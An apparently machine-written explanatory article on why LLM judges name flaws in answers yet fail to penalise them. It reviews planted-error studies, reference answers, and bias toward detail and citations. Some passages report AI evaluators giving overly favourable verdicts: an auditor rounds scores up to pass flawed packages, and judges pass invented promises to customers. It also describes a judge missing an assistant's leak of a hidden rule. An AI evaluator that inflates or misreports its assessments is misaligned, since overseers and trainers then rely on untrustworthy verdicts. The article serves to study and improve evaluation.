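# When LLM evaluators notice a flaw but do not weigh it in their verdict

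## Noticing a flaw and counting it: how an LLM judge reaches a verdict

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade or compare pieces of work, usually answers written by other language models. The judge receives the question, one or more answers and some instructions, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between answers. It usually also writes a short assessment, called a rationale. The rationale and the verdict often agree, but a judge can also write that a solution rests on a false step and then give that solution nearly full marks.

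Judges are much faster and cheaper than human graders, and their verdicts now shape a good deal of AI development. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) noted their influence on leaderboards, the public rankings of models, in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. Judges also supply the training signal for other models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied one such set-up in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. A model writes eight answers to each question, the judge's verdicts become numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Researchers call a judge that writes a rationale before its verdict, and whose verdicts train other models, a generative reward model. An error that doesn't lower the judge's score does more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because training then reinforces the answer that contains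 it. Other researchers have tried judges on students' mathematics, bar-exam essays and program code.

### The main formats

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks the judge to give its reasoning and then rate the response for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity with a single whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't specify how many points to deduct for an inaccuracy, or whether clarity can make up for it. This is holistic judging, in which the judge combines the criteria into one overall verdict without a set rule.

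In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two answers. This removes the need for a scale but makes penalties harder to see, because an answer can be penalized heavily for an error and still win on its other merits. A loss is therefore a clear sign of a penalty only when the two answers differ in little besides the error, or when the grading standard makes the error decisive. Pairwise choices can also conflict with scores. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test in which judges scored each answer twice and then chose between the same answers. They often rejected the answer they had scored higher on average, although the leading models were more consistent. A failure rate measured in one format therefore cannot be assumed to hold in the other.

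Either format can include a reference answer, a correct solution for the judge to compare against, which helps most where the judge may not know the facts. Either can also include a rubric, a set of written criteria with or without points attached. The judge may be given the criteria in its prompt and return a single overall verdict, as described in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), or it may answer yes or no to each criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists benchmarks for instruction following, research replication and medical chat that use the yes-or-no method.

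A judge's separate answers on each criterion need an aggregation rule, a stated procedure for combining them into one verdict. Zhang and colleagues add up the weights of the satisfied criteria and divide by the sum of all the positive weights. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that fails only the last one earns 8/10. A criterion can also carry a negative weight, so that a response loses reward for containing something it should not. How much each failure lowers the score is therefore fixed before the judge reads anything.

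The order of rationale and verdict matters too. Language models generate text from left to right, so a rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model check whether each rationale supported its verdict. In seven of eight settings, rationales supported the verdict more often when the verdict came first. The study used only two judge models, both small, but the result is what one would expect if a rationale written second justifies the verdict after the fact. It is a reason not to treat agreement between a rationale and a verdict as proof that the rationale produced the verdict.

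### Detection, weighting and four outcomes

An LLM judge can fail to penalise a flawed answer at two stages, detection and weighting. Detection is recognising that something in the answer is wrong, as shown by the judge's rationale or its reply to a separate question. Weighting is how much a recognised flaw or merit moves the verdict. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this distinction, using the terms perception and prioritisation. "Noticing" here refers to what a judge writes, without implying any inner experience.

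Suppose a medical answer recommends ten times the correct dose, and the grading standard requires a heavy deduction for that. Four things can happen:

- **Noticed and penalised.** The rationale identifies the dose as wrong and the score falls accordingly.
- **Noticed and unpenalised.** The rationale identifies the dose as wrong and the score stays high.
- **Unnoticed and unpenalised.** The rationale contains no objection to the dose, and the score is high.
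- **Penalised for some other reason.** The score falls because the answer is, say, too long, and the dose never comes up.

A flaw is noticed but unpenalised when the judge identifies it as a flaw but does not lower the verdict as much as the standard requires. A flaw that receives a token deduction can therefore qualify, if the standard calls for a large one.

An LLM judge can identify a flaw and still give too high a score. Doddapaneni and colleagues found cases where the judge's explanation reported a mistake in an altered answer, but the answer received the same score as the original. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges with expert graders, describes solutions by two students for which the judge names the key error and still awards too many marks. It attributes this more to the scoring policy than to error detection. Two chosen examples can't establish how common the failure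 is.

The last of the four outcomes is easy to overlook because a count of correct verdicts includes it among the successes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error, a known mistake inserted into an otherwise sound answer. They had another model check whether the rationales behind correct verdicts identified the relevant error or point of comparison. On a hard subset, 92% of the checked rationales from Claude Haiku 4.5 passed, against 44% from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The samples were tiny (the interval around the 44% runs from 11% to 78%), and the checking model was too strict with some sound rationales, so the true figures may be higher.

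*trajectory-judge* (2026) examines judges that review the recorded steps of AI agents. One judge flagged 257 of 300 faulty records but named the wrong type of fault in 74 of them. A flag alone is also weak evidence that a judge noticed the fault. A smaller judge in the same study produced only 15 distinct rationales across 400 verdicts and could not tell faulty records from clean ones.

### A worked example

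In an invented example, researchers plant one error in each of 100 otherwise sound answers, and the grading standard requires the judge to deduct points for every error. The judge names the error in its rationale for 50 answers and scores 30 of those lower than their sound versions. It also gives lower scores to 5 of the 50 answers whose errors it doesn't name.

| | Loses points | Loses no points | Total |
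|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale names the error | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Rationale does not name the error | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The weighting failure rate is the share of noticed errors that the judge did not penalise, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Someone who runs a leaderboard may care more about all 65 errors that went unpenalised, and why. The judge noticed 20 of those (31%) but did not weigh them in its verdict, and it never named the other 45.

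The two figures can differ widely. Suppose a better model names 90 of the 100 errors, but still deducts no points for 40% of the errors it names and still deducts points for one in ten of those it doesn't. It then leaves 36 named errors and 9 unnamed ones unpenalised. The weighting failure rate is still 40%, but weighting failures account for 36 of the 45 unpenalised errors, or 80%. The headline "judges ignore 40% of errors" would be wrong about both models, because the 40% applies only to errors that the judge named.

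In 5 cases, the judge gave a lower score without naming the error, and the reason is unclear. It may have lowered the score for something else, or its scores may vary from run to run. It may also have noticed the error without mentioning it.

That last possibility affects the whole table, because the number of "noticed" errors depends on how researchers look for them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checked chains of reasoning for missing steps. They found 31% of the omissions under a generic prompt and 79% under a prompt that listed types of error. The false alarm rate on sound chains was 20% under both prompts. A study that counts only the errors judges mention unprompted in their rationales will record fewer noticed errors than one that asks judges about the error directly, so the two can report different rates of weighting failure for the same judge.

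### When a case counts as a failure

A high score for a flawed answer is a weighting failure only if the flaw matters under the stated standard. Doddapaneni and colleagues checked this in advance by having human annotators accept an altered answer as flawed only if the alteration should logically lower its score. They also assembled 516 alterations that should not lower the score, to check for judges that mark everything down.

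Without such a step, the question may have no answer. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had human examiners and LLM judges grade the same Thai bar-exam essays. In three essays, the candidate reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. The official regulation gives 0–1 points for a right answer with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning, but has no rule for this omission. One examiner gave the three essays 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. The three LLM judges studied most closely gave between 5.5 and 7, and named the missing section in all nine of their rationales. Their penalties for the omission were far too small by the strict examiner's standard, but roughly right by the standard of the other two.

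The judge must also have identified the flaw as a flaw, not just mentioned the passage that contains it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example condensed from a real case. A coding assistant had a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When asked for a key, it refused and cited the rule. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, and passed it because it had refused to reveal secrets. In its rationale, the judge discussed the sentence that revealed the rule but did not object to it, so this was a detection failure.

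A judge may also object to an answer for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether answers cited technical standards that were still in force. They counted an error as caught only if the judge explained that a newer document had replaced the cited one. Their study also shows how a reply format can hide what a judge noticed. When the judges received an official-looking record that omitted some replacements, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 23 of 24 outdated citations without comment. The researchers then added a code for reporting a conflict between the record and the documents, and Gemini used it on 14 of the 24. A rationale that doesn't mention a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the judge missed it. However, the other three judges rarely or never used the code, so the format does not explain every omission.

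Finally, the flaw has to be real. Judges often object to sound work. Shah and colleagues gave four judges 48 correct answers that cited the current standard, along with the texts of both documents. Three of the judges raised some complaint about 19 to 22 of the answers. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models frequently rejected correct programs for faults that did not exist, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. If a judge names an imaginary bug and still gives full marks, the verdict is right but the rationale is wrong. For the same reason, Jin and Chen check separately whether a rationale supports the verdict and whether it matches the known bug. A judge's rationales can support its verdicts every time even when it rejects good code. Planting errors avoids most of this problem because the experimenters know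 what is wrong and where.

### Why a better error finder is not enough

If the judge in the invented example named all 100 errors and its weighting failure rate stayed at 40%, 40 errors would still not affect its verdict. This assumes that the judge would weigh newly found errors as often as the ones it had already named. It might weigh them less often, since the errors that a judge finds last may well be the ones that look minor.

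LLM judges already detect flaws well in some settings. When Peng and colleagues asked models whether long research reports met single, clearly written criteria, the best model scored 94.7% on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, about the same as the human annotators' 94.5%. As judges find more errors, how they weigh those errors accounts for a larger share of the failures that remain.

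Changing the rule that turns a judge's findings into a verdict can affect accuracy even when the findings stay the same. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), the same scores from one small judge lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points under one rule and raised it by 6.7 under another, compared with a majority vote among the candidate answers. Cao and colleagues tested the same idea on 21 judges. They kept each judge's comparisons of the answers on separate qualities, such as correctness and detail, and changed only how much each quality counted. Agreement with the reference choices rose for all 21 judges, from an average of 66.5% to 72.0%.

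## Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can tell whether a judge missed an error or noticed and ignored it by planting a single error in a sound answer and asking the judge to grade both versions. Because the versions differ only in that error, a lower score for the altered one suggests that the judge penalized the error, and an equal score means that it did not. The judge's rationale for the altered version shows whether it named the error.

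Grading the fault-free version matters as much as grading the altered one. *trajectory-judge* planted six kinds of fault in the records of a scripted customer-support agent, and four of them left the agent's final reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply could not detect those four kinds. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the records containing them, depending on the kind of fault, and it flagged the fault-free versions exactly as often. Without the fault-free versions, these flags would have looked like successful detection. Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. When the same judge ran again on a newer version of the software that serves the model, 111 of its 400 verdicts changed.

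### The FBI study

Doddapaneni and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind in 2024 and called their test set FBI, for "finding blind spots" with an "interpretable checklist". GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote answers to 500 prompts and then produced altered versions as instructed. Graduate students compared each altered answer with its original and corrected faulty alterations. The final set has 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 contain an error that should lower the score and 516 contain only harmless changes.

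The planted errors are of 22 kinds, across four types of task. Errors in factual answers include wrong names, wrong numbers, negated statements and the omission of a critical fact. In reasoning answers, they include miscalculations, wrong formulas, wrong units, and a wrong final result after correct working. In answers to prompts with explicit instructions, they include ignoring the requested format and doing less than the prompt asked. In long-form answers, they include spelling mistakes and muddled chronology.

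Five models served as judges, among them GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, which its makers had trained specifically for judging. GPT-4-Turbo worked under eleven different prompts. Four of them give the main picture:

| GPT-4-Turbo's prompt | What the percentage counts | Long-form errors | Factual errors | Instruction errors | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
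| Plain, with explanation | Score unchanged | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Rubric | Score unchanged | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Pairwise, with a named quality and rules | Original not preferred | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Reference answer | Full marks for altered answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

A low figure is good in the four error columns, and a high one is good in the last column.

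Under the plain prompt, which asked for an explanation and a score, GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged for 54% of factual errors. The other models that worked under this prompt did so for 73% to 95%. Results varied widely with the kind of error. GPT-4-Turbo marked down 82 of 91 incoherent answers but only 20 of 100 with spelling mistakes. It did best on reasoning, but when the working was correct and only the final result was wrong, it left the score unchanged 44% of the time.

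With a rubric, the figure for factual errors rose from 54% to 73%. The scoring scale, rather than the written criteria, may explain part of this increase. The rubric prompts used scores from 1 to 3, and a judge may not deduct a whole point out of three for one wrong date. Widening the scale to five points helped slightly.

Some of the plain prompt's apparent penalties were probably noise, because harmless changes also moved the score 29% of the time with that prompt, compared with only 4% with the rubric. Across all 1,884 errors, the plain prompt lowered the score in 51% of cases and the rubric in 33%. Subtracting the rates for harmless changes leaves 22 percentage points for the plain prompt and 29 for the rubric. This correction is rough because the harmless changes were not matched to the errors, but with it, the results no longer suggest that the rubric made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive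 to errors.

The 11% for grading with a reference answer is not directly comparable with the 54%, because it counts altered answers that received full marks, whereas the 54% counts scores that stayed the same. An answer that would score 9 out of 10 with or without the error would not count toward the 11%, even though the error did not change its score. Still, GPT-4-Turbo gave full marks to 63% of the harmlessly altered answers and only 11% of those with factual errors, so it was clearly responding to the errors when it had a reference. Llama 3 gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of the harmlessly altered ones, so much of its apparent skill at catching errors came from grading harshly overall.

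In the pairwise format, GPT-4-Turbo usually did not prefer the original answer to the altered one. When the prompt asked for a choice without an explanation, it preferred the original in 141 of 528 long-form comparisons, accepted both versions in 318, and never settled on the altered answer. A judge that declares a tie may have missed the error or treated it as too small to matter, and the verdict alone cannot show which.

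### Searching the rationales for ignored errors

Doddapaneni and colleagues then looked for errors that the judges had noticed but not penalised. They took the cases in which the altered answer had received the same score as the original and asked another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, whether the judge's explanation reported any mistake. If the answer was yes, they counted the error as noticed.

The search recovered only a few of the ignored errors, because most of the explanations contained no sign of a mistake. As far as the explanations show, the judges gave flawed answers the same score mainly because they had not detected the flaw. In the remaining cases, they reported a mistake but either disregarded it or considered it too slight to lower the score.

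The method could overcount or undercount the planted errors that the judges noticed. GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any reported mistake, so a complaint about another part of the answer would count as noticing the planted error. The judges had to justify a score but were not told to list every fault, so they may have left out flaws they considered minor.

A judge from 2024 that missed most planted errors had few chances to notice one and ignore it. The FBI result describes where those judges failed, but does not carry over to a judge that names nearly every error.

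### What a reference answer changes

If judges fail mainly because they miss errors, showing them the right answer should help. Several later studies found that it does, at least for questions with one right answer.

LLM judges tend to be generous when they have no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. It attributes this to how strong most responses look when a judge reads them alone. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied the same problem in three languages. They tested what the judge models knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared.

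A judge's ability to answer a question strongly affects how well it grades other answers to it. In *No Free Labels* (2025), judges without a correct reference agreed closely with human experts only on questions they could answer themselves. References written by experts largely closed the gap between these questions and the ones the judges could not answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested a cheaper method, in which the judge first answers the question and then uses its own answer as the reference. Judges became much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but worse at grading when it was wrong, because they penalised correct answers that differed from their own.

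Even a capable judge can miss a flaw when it lacks the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that had to report the average cost of adding a second floor to a house from three retrieved passages. It replied that the passages did not allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

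Most of the errors in their study arose naturally, and human annotators had marked them. On one dataset of this kind, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 on balanced accuracy without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it does not flag, so chance is 0.5. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet the worst judge with the source scored higher than the best one without it.

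A reference answer is a poor substitute for the source when a task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary of a news article in place of the article, and its balanced accuracy was 0.552, about the same as when it had neither text. Giving the judge the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point at a real defect, but adding the reference removed 82% of that gain. A summary can differ from the reference without being wrong, so a judge that treats every difference as a fault will raise false complaints.

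Incomplete references cause a similar problem on factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with reference answers graded 624 answers as right or wrong. It wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference left out something that was also correct.

The experiments so far concern detection. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) comes closer to testing weighting, because the judge's prompt already contained the information it needed. The researchers replaced correct references with ones that contradicted what the judge models believed, and told the judges to grade against the reference regardless. The judges often graded by their own beliefs, and changes to the prompt helped only a little. A judge that does this may notice the mismatch with the reference and overrule it, or may never make the comparison. The wrong verdict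 doesn't show which happened, so these results are not clear weighting failures. The setting is also artificial, since most users would want a judge to resist a false reference.

### Flaws that an auditor called critical

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer case in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They propose replacing the research paper with a structured package of files that records a project's claims, experiments, code, results and abandoned approaches. An AI auditor reviews each package, lists its findings and labels each one critical, major, minor or a suggestion. It also scores six qualities from 1 to 5, using a rubric that defines each score, and gives an overall grade.

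Liu and colleagues tested the auditor by planting five flaws in each of 23 packages built from machine-learning papers. The auditor found 95 of the 115 flaws. It caught all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment and all 23 that stretched a narrow result into a universal one. But it failed to detect 18 of the 23 experiments described as supporting a non-existent claim. Liu and colleagues attribute these misses to the auditor checking claims one by one, so that it never reaches an experiment that no claim mentions.

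Another planted flaw was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own records listed as a dead end. The auditor found this flaw in all 23 packages and labelled it critical in 22. The rubric includes a score for how honestly a package reports the paths its authors explored. This score should be 1 if the records contradict the claims and 2 if the documentation is mere boilerplate. The auditor gave a 3 or a 4 to all 22 packages where it had labelled the contradiction critical.

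These 22 cases meet the definition of a noticed but unpenalised flaw. In each, the flaw was real, the rubric fixed the score it deserved, and the auditor identified it as a serious fault but still scored the package too high. The weighting failure rate here is 22 out of 22. The scores are compared with the rubric, not with the same packages' scores before the errors were planted. A score of 3 may therefore include a deduction, but one that is too small by the rubric's standard.

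When giving overall grades, the auditor also rounded its average score up just enough to pass the acceptance threshold in 17 of the 23 packages, although each package contained five planted flaws. Such rounding can let a package through even if every individual score is right. Liu and colleagues conclude that a language model should produce the findings and a fixed calculation should produce the verdict.

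They tested a single auditor and designed the experiment to measure detection, so the scores were a by-product. Even so, the results show that an auditor can detect a flaw almost every time and still consistently fail to apply the stated penalty.

### Invented promises to a customer

A case in *trajectory-judge* looks similar but is harder to classify. Its support agent follows a written procedure for refunds, which includes a rule that the reply to the customer may assert only what the agent's records support. The experimenter took 50 correct runs and added one of four invented sentences to each reply. One sentence told the customer that their account had received a 10-euro voucher as an apology. Another told them that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the records.

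The main judge was a 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. It saw every step of each run and was instructed to check the steps in order. It flagged all 200 faults planted in the steps, where the reply was unchanged, and none of 100 clean runs. It flagged only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Eight of those 9 were the voucher sentence, which it caught every time, and it caught the other three sentences once in 42 attempts. In the cancelled-subscription case, the judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure correctly, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

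A keyword search of the rationales for the 41 misses found that 39 discussed the reply and that 11 named the invented sentence and accepted it. Those 11 should not be counted as noticed but unpenalised flaws, because mentioning the sentence does not show that the judge recognised it as a flaw. The judge may never have checked the sentence against the records, or it may have checked and wrongly found support. If it saw that the promise had no basis and let it pass, it failed at weighting, but a keyword search cannot identify such cases.

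Asking the judge separately which record supports each statement in the reply would help to settle the matter, but the study did not try this. It did try a different instruction, under which the judge saw every step but was asked to assess only the reply. Measured against clean runs, the judge's detection of invented promises went from 18 to 26 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. The counts of 39 and 11 are uncertain and could both be higher, because nobody classified the rationales by hand and six of them were cut off at a storage limit.

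The likeliest reading is that the judge concentrated on the steps, as its instructions told it to, and took the reply on trust.

### How natural the errors are

Planted errors are only useful if they resemble the ones that judges meet in practice, and the evidence on this is mixed. *trajectory-judge* compares the two directly. The experimenter cut 50 runs short before the agent had finished the task, and the step-checking judge flagged 44 of them. The experimenter also let a language model drive the agent for 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 in which the agent had stopped too early. The judge flagged only 6 of those. In the other 7, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution, a pattern that none of the planted errors imitated. These results suggest that planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, though they include only 13 natural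 cases.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, report a more reassuring result for factual errors. They had a language model and a human expert each write versions of the same answers with increasing amounts of error. Two evaluators then compared 100 pairs without knowing which version was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. The result covers only 20 questions, and they also note an earlier test set whose makers insisted on human-written errors because they had found machine-made ones systematically different.

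### Who sets the penalty

The experimenter also decides what penalty each error deserves. In the FBI study, annotators had to agree that an alteration deserved some penalty, but they did not say how large it should be, and the plain prompt did not include their standard. A grader who scores a long, useful answer for overall quality might reasonably ignore one misspelt word. For some of the 80 spelling mistakes that did not lower the scores of GPT-4-Turbo's answers, the missing penalty may therefore reflect a disagreement about standards more than a defect in the judge.

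The instruction can change which faults a judge should report. When the judge in *trajectory-judge* had to check each step, it flagged all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. When it saw the same steps but was told to report only faults that made the reply wrong, it flagged 6 of the 50. Not flagging the other 44 was arguably correct under that instruction.

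Gharsallah and colleagues prepare five versions of an answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many errors, and require only that scores fall from one version to the next, without setting a penalty for each error. In their example about American independence, the mildest alteration changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, and the most severe also says the colonies gained independence from Spain. LLM judges tracked these changes less well than a method that splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against the reference. Scores that stay flat across the versions show that a judge is insensitive to the amount of error, but not whether it missed the extra errors or gave them no weight.

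The auditor experiment gives stronger evidence on this point than the others because its rubric set a score for the exact flaw the researchers had planted, and the auditor had that rubric while it worked.

### Who reads the rationales

Another language model often judges whether a rationale names the planted error. In *FLAWS* (2025), which plants errors in scientific papers, the model that inserted the errors also decides whether another model has found them. Using the same model helps because it made the changes, but if it misdescribes one of them, it may repeat that mistake when it marks the replies.

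Zhang and colleagues told the model that checked their judges' rationales to mark a rationale and verdict as inconsistent if the rationale was too vague to support the verdict. A pair can therefore count as inconsistent even if the judge noticed no flaw, so the share of inconsistent pairs is not an estimate of how often judges ignore flaws they have found.

In their study of outdated technical standards, Shah and colleagues measured how much the detection rate depends on what counts as a catch. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted, two of the judges, a Qwen and a Gemma model, caught 62% and 76% of the faults. When the complaint had to name the outdated clause and explain that it was no longer in force, they scored 33% and 24% on the same replies, which put the Qwen model ahead. The stricter rule is closer to what detection means, but it was hard to apply. The researchers' automatic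 scorer agreed with a human reader on only 35 of 50 replies (70%), far below their target of 95%. Most disagreements were about whether a judge had named the wrong clause or given the wrong reason.

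## Experiments that set detail against accuracy

In most planted-error tests, the flawed answer has no advantage over the accurate one. In ordinary use, flawed answers often have some advantage, such as being longer, more specific or better sourced. A judge that prefers such an answer may have noticed the error but given more weight to the extra material. Some researchers therefore make the judge choose between an accurate, plainer answer and a fuller one that contains an error or unsupported claims.

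A judge that prefers a detailed answer with an error to a short, accurate one may simply have missed the error. A second comparison can test this by using two equally detailed answers, only one of which contains the error. Suppose the judge picks the accurate answer in 95 of 100 such pairs, but picks the flawed answer in 60 of 100 pairs when the accurate one is short. Missed errors probably don't explain most of those 60 choices, unless the error is easier to spot when the other answer has a matching passage to compare it with. A third comparison, between a detailed answer and a short one that are both accurate, measures how strongly the judge prefers detail when there is no error.

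Detail bias is a preference for longer, more specific or more comprehensive answers beyond what the grading standard allows. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) test one form of it by having a language model lengthen one of two answers without changing its correctness. If the judge then switches to the lengthened answer, length probably caused the switch. They test the effect of an invented book citation in the same way. They also list "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning and looks only at the final result. The test for this bias compares verdicts, so it can't distinguish ignoring a fallacy from missing it, even though the name suggests that the judge saw it.

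### An early result

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, expert annotators and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Some answers contained factual errors, while others were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The answers with factual errors ranked higher than the short or ungrammatical ones.

The ratings alone don't show whether the judges noticed the factual errors. Anyone who reads an answer can see that it is short or badly written, but only someone who knows the right date or looks it up will notice a wrong one. The judges could therefore have produced that ranking without deciding that facts matter less than grammar.

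Wu and Aji also had evaluators rate each quality separately. This improved the language models' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations. The models evidently had some ability to judge accuracy that their overall ratings did not reflect. Asking about accuracy separately may have stopped other merits from outweighing the errors, or it may have made the models check the facts.

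A later study, *Style Outweighs Substance*, reports that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. It concludes that judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. The lack of correlation is a good reason not to use these preferences to measure accuracy, but we can infer little from it about what a judge noticed in any one answer.

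### Choosing between supported and invented answers

Preferring the more detailed answer is a mistake only if the standard ranks accuracy above detail. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) sets such a ranking in ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied documents. The judge first considers whether a refusal to answer was justified. If both answers address the question, the judge should choose the more faithful one, meaning the one whose claims the documents support. Completeness decides only between equally faithful answers, and conciseness only between equally complete ones.

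In one pair, the question is who has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, and the documents name the Minnesota Timberwolves. Both answers give that team. The worse answer adds that the Los Angeles Lakers held the second pick and would have the first in 2018, which the documents do not support.

Each of 20 judges saw every pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and earned credit only for choosing correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, scored 55.3%, and the best model trained specifically for judging, SFRJudge-70B, scored 51.4%. The results on question-answering pairs show where they failed:

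| Better answer | Worse answer | Mean length in tokens, better / worse | o1 | SFRJudge-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an answerable question | Refuses | 108 / 95 | 96.0% | 87.6% |
| Refuses an unanswerable question | Invents an answer | 64 / 63 | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Faithful | Less faithful | 99 / 101 | 84.4% | 60.8% |
| More complete | Less complete | 98 / 113 | 48.4% | 40.8% |
| More concise | Padded | 116 / 281 | 15.3% | 44.7% |

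An error on the faithfulness pairs is weak evidence of detail bias, even though the pairs look like the natural test of detail against accuracy. Xu and colleagues kept the lengths close so that length would not decide the choice.

The unanswerable questions come closer to setting detail against accuracy, because the accurate response is a bare refusal and the other is a specific answer that a language model made up. o1 almost always identified an unwarranted refusal, but it consistently chose the warranted refusal in fewer than half of the pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that this reflects a bias towards concrete, substantive responses.

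The conciseness pairs measure how much extra material sways a judge when accuracy is equal, since the padded answer contains nothing false. o1 scored well below chance on them, although a bias towards one position in the prompt can also lower this score, because a judge that always picked the first answer would score zero. General ability did little to prevent low scores. OffsetBias, a judge with 8 billion parameters, scored 46.3% on the same pairs despite averaging only 32.6% across the whole benchmark.

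For six judges that write rationales, Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether the rationale behind each correct verdict relied on the right criterion. Counting a verdict as correct only if it did lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Correct verdicts mostly relied on the right criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but often relied on the wrong one for completeness and conciseness.

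This check covered only correct verdicts. When a judge chose an invented answer, nobody examined whether its rationale had called the answer unsupported. Judges often preferred the wrong answer, but the benchmark therefore doesn't show how often they did so despite noticing the flaw.

In another experiment in the same study, Xu and colleagues replaced the full order of priority with the one criterion that mattered for each pair. If the judges had been detecting the relevant differences but ranking them wrongly, this should have removed most of their errors. Scores rose only a little overall, so much of the difficulty had other causes, including judges changing their choice when the answers swapped places. The largest gains came on conciseness and unanswerable questions, where at least part of the original failure probably came from giving too much weight to substance and length.

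The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer scores should be interpreted carefully. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs for training and the other 400 for testing. This trains the judge on the benchmark's own order of priority, so its score is not comparable with o1's.

### Citations as a kind of detail

Citations can make an answer look more reliable without making it more accurate. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested how citations affect three newer judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The judges could choose either answer or declare a tie. Most of the questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different articles.

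The ordinary instruction was to choose the better answer overall. The correctness-first instruction was to decide correctness first, then break ties by how complete the relevant support was or how specific the reasoning was. The judge was not to count citation formatting, source titles, length or polish as advantages in themselves. The table compares the two instructions on three kinds of pair.

| Pair, and the outcome counted | Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
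|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers complete; the cited one wins | Ordinary | 93% | 37% | 1% |
| | Correctness-first | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cited answer slightly vaguer; it still wins | Ordinary | 50.5% | 10% | 24.5% |
| | Correctness-first | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cited answer lacks a supporting step; the complete one wins | Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| | Correctness-first | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |

Under the ordinary instruction, judges often used citations to choose between answers that were otherwise equal. How often they did so depended on the test set as well as the judge. On another set of equivalent HotpotQA pairs, DeepSeek chose the cited answer 47% of the time. The wins for slightly vaguer answers count less against the judges because both human annotators preferred the plain answer in only 1 of those 100 pairs, so the judges were mostly choosing between answers that people regarded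 as tied.

Citations swayed these judges when little else separated the answers, but when the cited answer lacked a step, both annotators preferred the complete, plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs. In one pair, both answers say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain answer explains how the Black Seminoles are connected to the Mascogos, the group that its evidence describes.

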